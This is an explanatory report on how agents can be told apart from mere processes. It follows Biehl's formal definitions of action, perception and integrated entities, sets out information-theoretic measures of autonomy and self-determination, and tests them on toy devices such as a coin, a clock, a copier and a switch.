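# Goal-directedness as the link between perception and action, and whether agents can be told from mere processes without it

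## Agents, actions, perceptions and goals

An agent is something that can act, and agency is the exercise of that ability. Living organisms are the standard examples, and human beings are the least disputed. Robots, companies and nation states are more doubtful. A falling stone, a clock and a source of noise are mere processes, which unfold by their own dynamics and have no goals. Philosophers, biologists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists all rely on the distinction between agents and mere processes, but they have no agreed test for it.

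In a very broad sense, agency is virtually everywhere, because any two things in a causal relation act on each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry points out. We therefore can't tell agents from mere processes by the word "act" alone. The encyclopedia's *Action* entry separates three grades of activity. Fire is active with respect to the log it burns. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not, and this is the difference at issue here. Human beings, according to a long philosophical tradition, also do things intentionally and for reasons.

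Physical law makes it hard to explain how an agent can make things happen, when things merely happen to a stone. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, a doctoral thesis in artificial life, presents this as a dilemma. If the laws of physics determine everything, whether exactly or only in probability, then whatever an agent seems to do is the result of those laws and not of the agent. So either the laws leave something open or there are no agents. Yet the same laws hold in a region with a person in it and in an empty one, and the two plainly differ, for example, as Biehl notes, in that the empty region is usually far less dangerous.

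Biehl works with toy universes called multivariate Markov chains to avoid assuming an answer based on intuition. Each is a set of cells that hold values, with fixed rules that give the probabilities of the next values from the present ones. The best-known example is the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A glider is a small pattern of "on" cells that travels across the grid. It is an entity, meaning a pattern in space and time that counts as one thing. No entity can override the rules, so if some entities in such a world are agents, they must differ from the others in their organisation and in their relation to their surroundings.

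### The three-part definition

The rise of robotics in the 1990s brought many definitions of an agent. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviewed many of them. Russell and Norvig's textbook of artificial intelligence counts as an agent whatever we can regard as sensing its surroundings and affecting them in turn, by means of sensors and effectors. Maes requires a system that tries to fulfil goals, while Smithers requires only that the system can start and keep up an interaction with its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues set aside the differences and described an agent, in terms they hoped nobody would dispute, as a system in an environment "doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". They drew three conditions from this description.

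An agent must first have individuality, meaning that it must mark itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container does not, because the container sets its limits. A clock does little better, because what belongs to it as a clock depends on its users' purposes. If an observer had to draw the boundary, that observer would already be an agent whose own boundary someone had to draw, and the explanation would never end.

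The next requirement is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is the source of its activity. Barandiaran and colleagues considered measuring this by energy use or by statistical influence, and found neither sufficient. Energy use fails because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and spends very little energy of its own. Statistical influence fails because someone diving off a cliff differs from someone falling off it only for a split second, after which gravity governs both. They settled on a weaker notion, modulation. At certain moments an agent alters the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other, as the diver's muscles do at the cliff edge, and the environment does not typically do the same in return.

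The last condition is normativity, which means that an agent can succeed or fail by some standard, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease meet the first two conditions because they come from the patient's own body, but no norm applies to them and nobody calls them actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the warming meets a norm of the kitten's own body, but the mother produces it. A bacterium that swims towards food under the control of its own metabolism meets all three conditions.

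*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) still starts from this list, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, restate it in four parts by separating having a goal from steering towards it. They also warn that every part depends on a prior choice of frame, most plainly the choice of where the agent's boundary lies. A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it, and the perceptions and actions change accordingly. Anyone judging whether something is an agent therefore has to state its boundary first.

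Barandiaran and colleagues also require that an agent's norms arise from the conditions of its own survival as an organised system, but Biehl does not. His thesis's working definition is that an agent is an entity within a larger system that shows perception, action and goal-directedness. The system must be larger than the entity for as long as the entity exists, so an agent can never be everything there is. Biehl names perception explicitly because so many earlier definitions include it. He lets any agent have any goals, and concedes that this makes the definition very weak. That weakness is useful here, because requiring self-maintenance would exclude simple devices before we could ask what their goals, if any, contribute.

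### Why the three parts need separate definitions

Much of philosophy treats goals as part of what action is. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard conception, intentional action is the fundamental notion, and other actions count as actions only because of their connection with intentional ones. Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Anyone who starts from this conception has already assumed the link between action and goals, and so can no longer ask what goals add.

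Definitions of agency also risk being circular. Many of those that Barandiaran and colleagues reviewed use words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal" without explaining them, so a reader must first find out whether a system acts to know whether it is an agent. They conclude that a definition of agency should not presuppose action. Biehl has a more practical reason for not presupposing it. In a universe of cells and rules, nothing is labelled as an action or a goal, so each notion needs its own construction.

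Biehl treats an action, roughly, as a change in an entity that its surroundings did not determine, and a perception as a difference in the surroundings that affects what the entity does next. Neither definition involves a purpose. An entity that acts counts as goal-directed if its actions are goal-directed. Biehl's thesis formally defines entities, actions and perceptions but not goal-directedness, and Biehl calls the result "proto-agents". The missing definition matters because a random event can meet the definition of an action. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) relies partly on goal-directedness to keep such events from counting as the actions of agents.

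That suggests that goals tie what a system does to what it perceives. Here, "dependence" means that actions vary with perceptions, and "adaptation" means dependence that serves a goal.

### The perception-action loop

The usual model of a system in its environment is the perception-action loop, in which the two influence each other step by step. The idea goes back at least to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in 1920. In *Organization of the Information Flow in the Perception-Action Loop of Evolved Agents*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2004) represented the loop as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it directly. The variables at each time step are the sensor reading, the system's memory, its output, and the rest of the environment. The environment determines the reading, possibly with some noise. The reading and the memory together determine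 the output and the next state of the memory. The output then helps determine the next state of the environment, which produces the next reading.

A night-light with a one-bit sensor is about the smallest example. The sensor reads dark or light, and the lamp is on or off. If the lamp shines on its own sensor, it creates a feedback loop in which darkness switches the lamp on, the sensor then reads light and switches the lamp off, and the night-light flickers.

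Biehl shows how to recover the perceptions when a model contains only a memory and an environment. Two states of the environment, *e* and *e′*, count as the same perception if they have the same effect on the memory, whatever state the memory is in:

*p*(*m′* | *m*, *e*) = *p*(*m′* | *m*, *e′*) for every present memory state *m* and every next one *m′*.

For the night-light, all shades of dusk below the sensor's threshold are the same perception. Outputs are constructed similarly, by grouping memory states that have the same effect on the environment. Biehl proves that adding these variables leaves the probabilities of the original ones unchanged, so the environment influences the system only through the perceptions.

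This notion of perception is so broad that a stone warming in the sun has perceptions, if its temperature is part of its state. The model is also symmetrical. Swapping the labels "memory" and "environment" in Biehl's two-variable version leaves its structure unchanged, so we cannot tell from the loop alone which half is the agent. The literature on the loop uses "action" for anything that passes from the system to the environment, even if the environment determined it in advance, so "output" is a safer word.

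A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives a system's output for each history of perceptions. "On when dark" is a policy for the night-light, and so is "toss a coin and ignore the sensor". "On after two dark readings in a row" is also a policy, but it needs memory. *Empowerment* (2013) distinguishes loops with memory from loops without it, where the output can depend only on the current reading.

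### Measuring uncertainty and dependence

Three quantities from information theory put numbers on these relations. Entropy is the uncertainty about something, in bits:

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

If the night-light's sensor is shielded from its own lamp and its surroundings are dark half the time, at random, its reading has an entropy of one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In a cellar that is always dark, the entropy is zero.

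Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one variable when another is known. Here, *H*(*A* | *S*) is the uncertainty about the lamp, *A*, given the reading, *S*. It is zero under the policy "on when dark", because the reading determines whether the lamp is on, and one bit under the coin-tossing policy, because the reading gives no information about the lamp.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

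*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A* | *S*).

The mutual information between the reading and the lamp is one bit for "on when dark" and zero for the coin-tosser. For a faulty night-light that does the wrong thing at random one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits, because the reading leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the lamp. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so we need the arrows of the loop to tell whether the reading drives the lamp or the lamp drives the reading.

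Klyubin and colleagues used the measure to evolve controllers for a simulated agent. The agent moved on a grid around a signal source, with a sensor that pointed to the neighbouring cell where the signal was strongest. The evolutionary search favoured controllers whose final memory state had the most mutual information with the agent's starting position. Controllers that could move freely captured clearly more of this information than those that had to follow the signal, since a well-chosen movement changes what the sensor picks up next. The experiment's goal was in the scoring rule that the researchers chose, and none of the four variables in the loop represents it.

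### Five test systems

Five very simple systems, devised for this report, are used to compare the definitions and tests. Each system is a device that, at each step, receives a fair random bit *s*, independent of all earlier ones, and outputs a bit *a*. The boundary runs around the device, so *s* comes from outside. A phase or setting is "hidden" if it is inside the device, where an observer can learn about it only from the outputs.

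| System | What it does | Sample outputs for the inputs 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Puts out a fresh random bit | 0 0 1 0 1 1 |
| Clock | Alternates between 0 and 1 from a hidden starting phase | 1 0 1 0 1 0 |
| Copier | Puts out *s* | 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Switch | Puts out *s* or its opposite, according to a hidden setting that never changes | 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Learner | Works like the switch, but its setting moves to whichever of the two rules is rewarded | 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

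The coin's row is one of 64 equally likely rows. The clock happens to start at 1, and the switch is set to "opposite". The learner starts by copying, but its surroundings reward the opposite rule, and its setting changes after the third step.

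## Defining action without goals, and why random events then count

Philosophers often describe an action as something an individual makes happen. No entity in Biehl's toy universes can do this, because the fixed rules already set the probability of everything that can happen around it and after it. A glider's cells influence their neighbours, but only according to the rules, so the glider adds nothing of its own. Biehl therefore needs a substitute for "making something happen" that does not mention purposes.

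### Action as what the surroundings cannot foresee

Biehl starts from how people use the word "action". We usually attribute actions to a bounded region, such as a body or a brain, whose inner workings we can't see or don't understand. We don't count a sunrise as an action, because we understand it and can predict it.

People used to see lightning as an action. Many Romans of the first century BCE attributed thunder and lightning to the gods, a belief that Lucretius attacked, and lightning in particular was thought to be Zeus's way of punishing people. In the nineteenth century, Nietzsche still saw a reason to object to treating "the lightning" as a subject and its flash as a deed. Now that electrodynamics explains it, lightning is hardly more special than a falling apple. Biehl believes that human action would look no more special to us if we could track everything that happens in a brain.

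On this view, whether an event is an action depends on the observer. To avoid having to specify one, Biehl looks for events that no observer within the system could foresee. Suppose that two situations differ only inside an entity. Every observer outside it is then in the same state in both, so none can tell them apart or foresee what follows from the difference. Unlike lightning, which was an action only for people who did not understand it, these events are therefore actions for everyone in the entity's surroundings.

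Truly random events pass this test better than anything else. If an event is statistically independent of every other event in the universe, no observer can predict it, whatever that observer sees or knows. Biehl does not want to count such events as actions. The events he has in mind result from a hidden state inside an entity, so a being outside the universe who saw everything could predict them, though it could not predict a random event.

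An obvious remedy is to require that the all-seeing outsider be able to predict an action. Biehl compares this to the widely held view that agents initiate their actions, but he does not adopt it. He relies instead on the choice of entities. The parts of an entity should be connected with each other, so an entity should not include an event that is independent of everything else. Biehl and Polani add that independent events do not seem useful for achieving a particular goal, though they concede that random number generators are useful and might be a counterexample. For instance, a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random can't be outguessed.

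### The four conditions

An entity in this framework is a finished pattern, which already includes the results of anything it ever did. To find out whether it acted, Biehl asks what else could have stood in its place. A history, in what follows, is a complete record of the values of all cells at all steps. Take an entity *x* that occurs in some possible history and exists at both step *t* and step *t* + 1. It performs an action at step *t* if there is an entity *y*, which also exists at both steps, such that:

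1. *y* occurs in a different history, which also has a probability above zero;
2. at step *t*, *x* and *y* occupy the same cells;
3. at step *t*, all other cells have the same values in both histories;
4. at step *t* + 1, *x* and *y* differ.

The action is the state of *x* at step *t* + 1. Biehl calls *y* the co-action entity and its state at step *t* + 1 the co-action. The conditions are symmetrical, so *y* also acts in its own history.

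When a frog on a log jumps into the water, the jump is an action if there could have been a frog on the log that stayed put while everything around the log was exactly the same. By the same reasoning, the other frog's staying put is also an action.

The two entities can differ at the next step in two ways. If they occupy the same cells but with different values, as when a frog changes colour where it sits, Biehl calls this a value action. If they occupy different cells, as the jumping frog and the sitting frog do, he calls it an extent action. A value action need not affect anything outside the entity, then or later, but an extent action always makes some difference, because it changes which cells belong to the entity and which to its surroundings. In the perception-action loop only value actions are possible, since the system's memory is always the same variable. Biehl leaves open whether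 agents that can also perform extent actions are more capable.

These conditions are deliberately weak. The entity's state at step *t* need not be related to its state at step *t* + 1, and *x* and *y* may even be exactly alike at step *t*. No one has to notice the difference afterwards.

Although nobody has ever experienced a second history, Biehl argues that the alternatives matter to anyone who tries to model the world from within it. An observer facing an entity that is about to act can't tell which of the two will follow, and so has to be prepared for both. Biehl and Polani point out that an observer who distinguished the two entities in the past must have forgotten the difference by step *t*, because condition 3 makes the observer's state the same in both histories. A stricter version of the definition requires the surroundings to be identical for several steps before the action.

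In the perception-action loop, the four conditions reduce to a simple formula. If *M* is the system's memory and *E* its environment, the system performs actions at step *t* exactly when

*H*(*M*ₜ₊₁ | *E*ₜ) > 0.

An action requires two different next states to be possible in the same environment, so some uncertainty about the next state remains even when the environment is known. Without actions, each state of the environment allows only one next state, and the uncertainty is zero. With *n* possible next states, it is at most log₂ *n* bits. Biehl and Polani note that this quantity was already part of a measure of autonomy, under the name "non-heteronomy", meaning that the environment does not determine the system.

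### Two bits that never change

Biehl tried the definition on two very small Markov chains. The simpler one consists of two independent bits over three steps. Each bit starts as 0 or 1 at random and then keeps its value, so there are four possible histories, each with a probability of one quarter.

Two of these histories differ only in the top bit, which is always 1 in one history and always 0 in the other. The bottom bit is always 0 in both. At the first step, the two versions of the top bit occupy the same cell in identical surroundings, and at the second step they differ. All four conditions hold, so the top bit performs a value action even though it never changes, because the definition compares two histories rather than two moments in one history. In the same sense, a red marble in a sealed box would act if it could have been blue.

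Biehl does not find this result surprising for such a weak definition, because each bit determines its own future and is independent of the rest of the system. The example also bears on the dilemma that either the laws of physics leave something open or there are no agents. Once the starting values are set, the rules of this chain leave nothing open, yet it contains actions. The definition only requires that the entity's *surroundings* leave something open, so a great many things count as acting.

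### Integrated entities

Since Biehl relies on the choice of entities to exclude random events, he needs a criterion for what counts as an entity. Without one, half a glider together with a block at the far end of the grid would be as good an entity as a whole glider. He proposes that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Half a soap bubble, for example, exists only for a split second, while a whole one can last for minutes, so wherever there is half a bubble, the other half is very likely there too. The same goes for an arm and the rest of a body, but not for a monkey's leg and a piece of tree trunk. The parts can also be stages in time, as when a bubble at one moment makes a bubble at the next moment more probable.

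To measure this, Biehl divides a pattern into parts and compares the probability of the whole pattern with the probability it would have if the parts were independent. He does this for every possible division and keeps the lowest result, which he calls complete local integration:

*ι*(pattern) = the minimum, over all divisions, of log₂ [ *p*(pattern) / (*p*(part 1) × *p*(part 2) × …) ].

A pattern is an integrated entity if this number is above zero. When one of the constant bits has the value 1 at two successive steps, the whole pattern has a probability of 1/2, and so does each of its two parts, which gives log₂ (1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit. For two successive heads from a fair coin, the whole has a probability of 1/4, which equals the product of its parts' probabilities, so the result is zero. *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani,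 2017) shows that in any set of independent variables, no pattern larger than a single variable is integrated. An entity must last for at least two steps to act, so events that are independent of everything else can't be actions of integrated entities.

One weakness of the criterion is that it accepts as an entity a constant bit at the first and third steps without the second, so an entity can vanish for a step and then return. Biehl and colleagues also acknowledge that their reasons for the criterion are intuitive. They know of no formal problem that integrated entities solve, and they see a risk that such entities are artefacts of a badly conceived approach.

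It is also very hard to apply. Two bits over three steps make six cells, which can be divided into parts in 203 ways. A seven-by-seven patch of the Game of Life over three steps has 147 cells and 2¹⁴⁷ conceivable histories, too many for any computer to go through. So nobody has checked by direct calculation whether gliders are integrated entities, and Biehl's test cases use only two bits.

### Two bits with noise

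The second chain also has two bits and three steps, but it is noisy. At each step, the pair of bits stays the same with probability 0.97 and changes to each of the three other combinations with probability 0.01. All 64 histories are now possible, although the four in which nothing changes account for about 94% of the probability.

In the simplest cases, the integration measure excludes noise. For example, a single bit keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.98. When it does, the bit at those two steps has an integration of about 0.97 bits. When it flips, the integration is about −4.6 bits, so the bit before the flip and the bit after it do not form an entity.

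Yet Biehl found two integrated entities that are identical at the first step, in identical surroundings, and still differ at the second. The table shows such a pair, with each entity's cells in bold.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A, top bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| History A, bottom bit | **1** | **1** | 0 |
| History B, top bit | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| History B, bottom bit | **1** | 0 | **1** |

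In both histories, the entity at step 1 consists of the bottom bit, with value 1, and the top bit is 0. At step 2, the entity in history A is still in the bottom bit, while the one in history B has moved to the top bit. This counts as an extent action, but nothing at step 1, inside or outside the entity, determines which history follows. The outcome depends only on the noise, so even the all-seeing outsider could not have predicted it.

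The integration measure excludes only what is independent of everything else, so it does not exclude this. Each bit in the chain depends strongly on its own previous value, and the noise only weakens that dependence.

Some of the strangeness may also come from the choice of entities rather than the definition of action, because Biehl's conditions allow an entity and its alternative to occur in the same history. For example, both of the bold patterns occur in the most ordinary kind of history, where the top bit stays 0 and the bottom bit stays 1. Biehl suggests taking the entities of each history from a single division of that history, so that they can't overlap, but he leaves this to future research.

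Biehl also found extent actions in the noisy chain that make more sense. In these, the two entities have different values at the first step, and this difference could explain why they occupy different cells at the second. But noise alone can produce the same kind of result, so he no longer considers that interpretation safe.

### Four possible responses

Biehl discusses four ways of dealing with the noise-driven action.

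One response is to strengthen the definition of action by requiring that an entity's state at one step determine its state at the next to some degree. This would exclude the pair in the table, because the two entities are alike at step 1 and their states then can't explain their later difference. It would not exclude the constant bit, which completely determines its own next value. Biehl objects that the notion of an entity then adds little. If the definition of action already connects one step with the next, one might as well define actions and perceptions directly and let the entity emerge from them, or ignore it. He considers this a valid approach, but it does not fit his own, which starts from entities. Measures that separate an entity's self-determination from noise take this approach.

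The definition of an entity could also be too weak, though Biehl would find this surprising, since a pattern has to pass the test for every possible division into parts. The entity in history A has an integration of about 0.97 bits, and the one in history B only about 0.014. A threshold between these values would remove the troublesome entity in history B, but one would need a reason for choosing that particular threshold.

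The result may also be unintuitive but not wrong. The integration measure covers all cells and all steps at once, so it may connect the parts of an entity in ways that are not visible from one step to the next. An action that looks random might then be less random than it seems. But this would undermine the argument behind the definition. Biehl had reasoned that if two entities have the same surroundings and then differ, the difference must come either from the entity or from chance. Here it does not come from the entity, so either there is some third source, which he finds strange, or randomness is a kind of action.

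The remaining response is that goal-directedness solves the problem. Biehl expects goals to connect an entity's perceptions with its actions, because an entity can only behave in a goal-directed way if its actions are adapted to its perceptions. The noise-driven event could then remain an action, or a "proto-action", but the entity that performs it could never be an agent. Biehl has no formal definition of goal-directedness with which to test this expectation. He also admits that this response does not fix the definition of action: "Again it seems we would have to accept random events as actions." He concludes that all four responses have problems.

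The appeal to goals is the only response that excludes sources of noise from the class of agents without changing the definition of action or entity. But it applies to entities rather than to individual events. A person with Parkinson's disease has goals, and the person's tremor may well meet the four conditions. If it is enough that the person has goals, the tremor is an action of an agent, just as reaching for a cup is. To exclude the tremor, we would have to check separately whether each action is adapted to what the person perceives.

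### The coin and the copier

The coin acts as much as a one-bit device can. Whatever its surroundings, its next output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the conditional entropy is one bit, the maximum. Every toss is an action, and the side that did not come up is its co-action. This assumes that the device counts as an entity because we drew a boundary around it. If only integrated patterns counted, a bare sequence of tosses would not be an entity and could not act.

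The copier never acts. Its next output is the bit *s* it receives, which is part of its surroundings. The surroundings therefore determine the next output, so its conditional entropy given them is zero.

The copier perceives the difference between 0 and 1, because its input affects what it does next, while the coin perceives nothing. The coin therefore fails the working definition of an agent, whether or not we require goals. But requiring both action and perception is not enough to exclude noise. A copier that gets one bit in ten wrong at random, like the faulty night-light, still perceives its input, and it now acts as well, since the fault makes either output possible for any given input. Biehl likewise found an entity in the noisy chain that both acts and perceives at the same step. Something must also connect a system's perceptions and actions in the right way, and this is the best reason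 for bringing in goals.

Requiring goals would not make the copier an agent, though, because the requirement can only exclude candidates, and the copier is already excluded for not acting. A night-light that comes on whenever it is dark does not act either, however well this serves its owner, but it would begin to act if it developed a random fault. One can defend this verdict by saying that a device is only a tool if its surroundings determine everything it does.

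The switch makes that defence harder to accept. When its hidden setting is "copy", it gives the same output as the copier for every input. Yet it acts, because it could have been set to "opposite" in the same surroundings, provided that nothing in those surroundings holds a record of how it responded before. The clock acts under the same condition, because its phase could have been different. The copier and a switch set to "copy" differ only in that the rule "put out *s*" is one of the system's fixed laws in the copier and part of the device's own state in the switch.

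## Excluding randomness by requiring that a system determine its own actions

The switch and the coin both act because their surroundings don't determine the switch's setting or the coin's next toss. But the setting is part of the switch, while nothing inside the coin determines how it will land. We could therefore exclude the coin without mentioning goals, by requiring that an action come from the system's own earlier state. Biehl suggests a stronger definition of action based on this idea, which already had a mathematical form before his thesis.

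In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) proposed a quantitative measure of autonomy that combines non-heteronomy with self-determination, in which the system's present state helps determine its next one. They took the boundary between system and environment as given. Biehl points out that his own definition of action ensures only non-heteronomy.

### Splitting the uncertainty

The measure is the mutual information between successive states of the system, given the history of the environment. In other words, it is the number of bits that the system's present state adds to a prediction of its next state, for someone who already knows the environment. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it as a difference between two conditional entropies. If we look back only one step, this is

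*I*(next; own state | environment) = *H*(next | environment) − *H*(next | own state, environment).

Moving the last term to the other side gives

*H*(next | environment) = *I*(next; own state | environment) + *H*(next | own state, environment).

The left-hand side must be above zero for a system to act in Biehl's sense. The right-hand side splits this quantity by source. The own-state term is the part that the system's present state accounts for. The last term is the uncertainty that remains when we know both the system and its environment, so we can read it as noise. The self-determination requirement is that the own-state term be above zero.

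The table gives the values, in bits, for one step of four of the test systems. "Next" is the next output. The clock's two hidden phases are equally likely, as are the switch's two hidden settings.

| System | Uncertainty given the environment | Own-state term | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows the clock's surroundings but not its phase can't tell whether 0 or 1 comes next, and learning the phase removes all of this uncertainty. Learning the switch's setting does the same for someone who already knows its input. Knowing the copier's surroundings leaves no uncertainty about what it does next. The coin has one bit of uncertainty, but nothing about its present state reduces it.

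The requirement also excludes the copier that gets one bit in ten wrong. This is a success because the copier both acts and perceives, and only the appeal to goals seemed able to exclude it. Its fault leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its action, all from noise. A switch with the same fault meets the requirement because about 0.53 bits come from its own state, although the other 0.47 come from noise. Excluding systems whose uncertainty is mostly noise would require a threshold and a reason for choosing it.

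A system can pass the test even if some of its outputs are random, because mutual information is an average. Suppose a device is equally likely to be in a steady mode, in which it always outputs 1, or a random mode, in which it chooses 0 or 1 by tossing a fair coin. Its own state accounts for about 0.31 of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about its next output, so it passes, even though every output in the random mode is decided by chance.

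### Clocks and pseudo-random numbers

The clock gets the highest score possible for a one-bit device, and so does a bit that never changes, if its value is hidden from its surroundings. *Hybrid Life* (2022), a survey, sums up one proposal of this kind as "the more self-predictability, the more agency". By that rule, a good clock would rank among the strongest agents.

The proposal comes from research originally about biological individuals. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) looked for groups of variables that carry information from their own past into their own future. They did not expect this criterion alone to separate living things from everything else, so they also relied on robustness, meaning mechanisms that monitor a system's internal states and keep deviations small. A deviation is a departure from some standard, so this addition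 brings back something close to a goal.

A pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers by applying a fixed rule to a hidden state, is an even harder case than the clock. A very small one might store a number from 0 to 15 and, at each step, multiply it by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 0, it goes through 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1 and 8, and visits all sixteen numbers before it repeats. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever the new number is 8 or more, and 0 otherwise. If every starting number is equally likely, its next output has one bit of uncertainty for an outsider and none for someone who knows the stored number. The generator therefore has the same values as the clock.

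Practical generators work on the same principle with far larger states, and their output can be very hard to tell from coin tosses. So of two devices that behave almost identically, one can meet the requirement while the other fails it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who takes each move from a good generator is as hard to outguess as one who uses a truly random source, but only the generator's moves come from an earlier state. If randomness can serve a goal, as Biehl and Polani suspected, it is odd to exclude one and not the other.

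The line also moves with the level of description. How a real coin lands depends on its speed and spin when it leaves the thumb. If we include the thumb in the device, and the speed and spin in the device's state, then that state determines the toss, and the coin becomes a kind of pseudo-random generator. Albantakis notes that the noise term is zero for any deterministic system. If the laws of physics are deterministic, a complete description would therefore contain no noise, and whatever a system's surroundings left undetermined would count as self-determined. The requirement excludes the coin only if the laws are truly random or the description omits the details that determine the toss.

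### Dividing the credit between system and environment

The measure also depends on how far back we look. Suppose a copier outputs the bit it received one step earlier. Given only the present input, its stored bit accounts for one full bit of its next output, so the copier seems to determine itself. Given the previous input as well, the own-state term falls to zero, because the copier's memory is only of its surroundings. This is a good reason to use the environment's history, as Bertschinger and colleagues do. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, found that autonomy measured this way is closely related to memory.

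Albantakis leaves open whether a memory of the environment should count towards autonomy. If it doesn't, the learner ranks below the clock, which is strange because the clock ignores its environment. Once the learner has settled on the rewarded rule, anyone who knows which rule the environment has been rewarding can infer the learner's setting, so its own-state term is zero. The clock keeps its full bit because its phase is unrelated to its environment.

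One alternative is to leave the environment out and measure only how well the system's present state predicts its next one. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend this when the system has full control over its environment, because the environment's history may then be a record of what the system did. For example, someone who has just heard a clock tick can predict the next tick, but doesn't drive the clock. When the system and environment influence each other, the statistics alone don't show which of them produced a correlation.

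Krakauer and colleagues treat the two measures as two ways of dividing the same predictability between system and environment. In the learner's case, we can treat its setting as its state and assume that each rule is equally likely to be rewarded. Once the learner has settled, its current setting predicts its next one perfectly, which gives one bit if we ignore the environment and zero if we take it into account. The difference is the bit of information that the setting carries about the environment.

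For the switch's output, the difference has the opposite sign. Knowing the setting alone does not help to predict the next output, because the input is random. Knowing the input alone does not help either, but the two together determine the output. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases synergistic, and their standard example is "exclusive or", the logical operation that the switch performs. Bertschinger and colleagues concede that in these cases we can't attribute the result to the system or the environment alone. So assigning the one bit in the table to the switch is partly a convention, because the switch and its input produce it jointly.

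Some of these difficulties disappear if we intervene instead of only observing. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for systems whose interactions are known. The version that Albantakis uses sets the system and its sensors to each of their possible states with equal probability, even states that don't occur in normal operation. If 99 in 100 switches left the factory set to "copy", the own-state term would fall from one bit to about 0.08, even though the mechanism was the same. Intervening restores the full bit. It also restores it for the learner, because turning its setting by hand changes its next output, and for the clock with a listener, so all three systems have the same value.

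### Entities first or actions first

Biehl objects that building self-determination into the definition of action leaves little role for entities. He credits the alternative, defining only actions and perceptions and letting the entity emerge or drop out, to personal communication with Nathaniel Virgo, another artificial life researcher.

A clear advantage of starting from entities, as Biehl does, is that they specify which variables make up the system at each step. We need to know this because the entropies above compare a system's state now with its state at the next step. Identifying the variables is easy in the perception-action loop, where the memory is always the same variable, but a glider keeps moving to new cells, so we need a way to tell which pattern at the next step is still the same glider. However, Biehl notes that nobody had yet found information-theoretic expressions for extent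 actions, in which an entity and its alternative occupy different cells. The noise-driven action that caused the problem in his noisy chain is an extent action, so the formula can't exclude it as it stands.

Krakauer and colleagues show how entities might emerge instead. They start with an arbitrary group of variables and add others for as long as this makes the group better at predicting its own future. They prove that neither autonomy measure can fall when the system grows, so the search has to stop where further additions bring no gain. The search may not end at the system we asked about. Suppose that a clock supplies a copier's input. The copier alone has no self-determination, but the copier and the clock together have one bit of it, so the search would extend the boundary to include the clock. An answer about this larger system does not help much in deciding whether the copier is an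 agent.

### Origin in the agent

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers similarly accept that an agent has to initiate its own actions, but they disagree about what that involves. On the event-causal account, the most widely accepted, an agent initiates an action when its own mental states and events cause the action. On the agent-causal account, the agent causes the action as a lasting thing, and this can't be reduced to causation by the agent's states. Volitionists trace actions to uncaused acts of will.

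Self-determination fits the event-causal account best, since both place the origin of an action in an earlier state, and it fits the other accounts badly. The entropy identity has terms only for what the environment determines, what the system's own state accounts for, and noise. An uncaused act of will that no earlier state made more likely would count as noise, like the coin toss. A volitionist would reject this, but would then have to explain how such an act differs from chance. Critics already object that volitionists don't explain what an agent's control consists in.

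Even on the event-causal account, an inner cause is not enough to make a movement an action. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a climber holding another man on a rope intends to let go to be rid of the weight and the danger. The intention unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His own earlier intention to let go caused the movement, yet he has not acted. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Defenders of the account therefore require that the mental states cause the movement in the right way. They also require states of the right kind, such as a desire for something and a belief about how to get it. The clock's phase is neither, and the account has to mention goals to explain what the phase lacks.

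Requiring self-determination therefore achieves part of what Biehl hoped to achieve with goals. Given a fixed boundary and a fixed level of description, it separates what a system's own state determines from what is left to chance, without referring to purposes. But it does not require a system's outputs to depend on its inputs. The clock would output the same bits whatever it received, while the switch's output changes with its input, and the learner also changes its rule when the other rule is rewarded.

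## What it takes for actions to be adapted to perceptions

We need to know which differences in its surroundings a system perceives before we can ask when its dependence on those surroundings serves a goal. Biehl treats states of the environment as one perception if they have the same effect on what the system does next.

In his example, the environment has three possible states and the system has two possible next states. We fix the system's present state and write down the probability of each next state for each state of the environment. Here *q*, *r* and *s* are probabilities, and *s* is not the input bit of the test systems.

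| Environment | Probability of the first next state | Probability of the second |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | *q* | 1 − *q* |
| *e*₂ | *r* | 1 − *r* |
| *e*₃ | *s* | 1 − *s* |

If all three probabilities are equal, the environment makes no difference to the next state and the system perceives nothing. If *q* = *r* but *s* differs, the system has two perceptions, because it responds to *e*₁ and *e*₂ in the same way. If all three differ, it has three perceptions and distinguishes every state of the environment.

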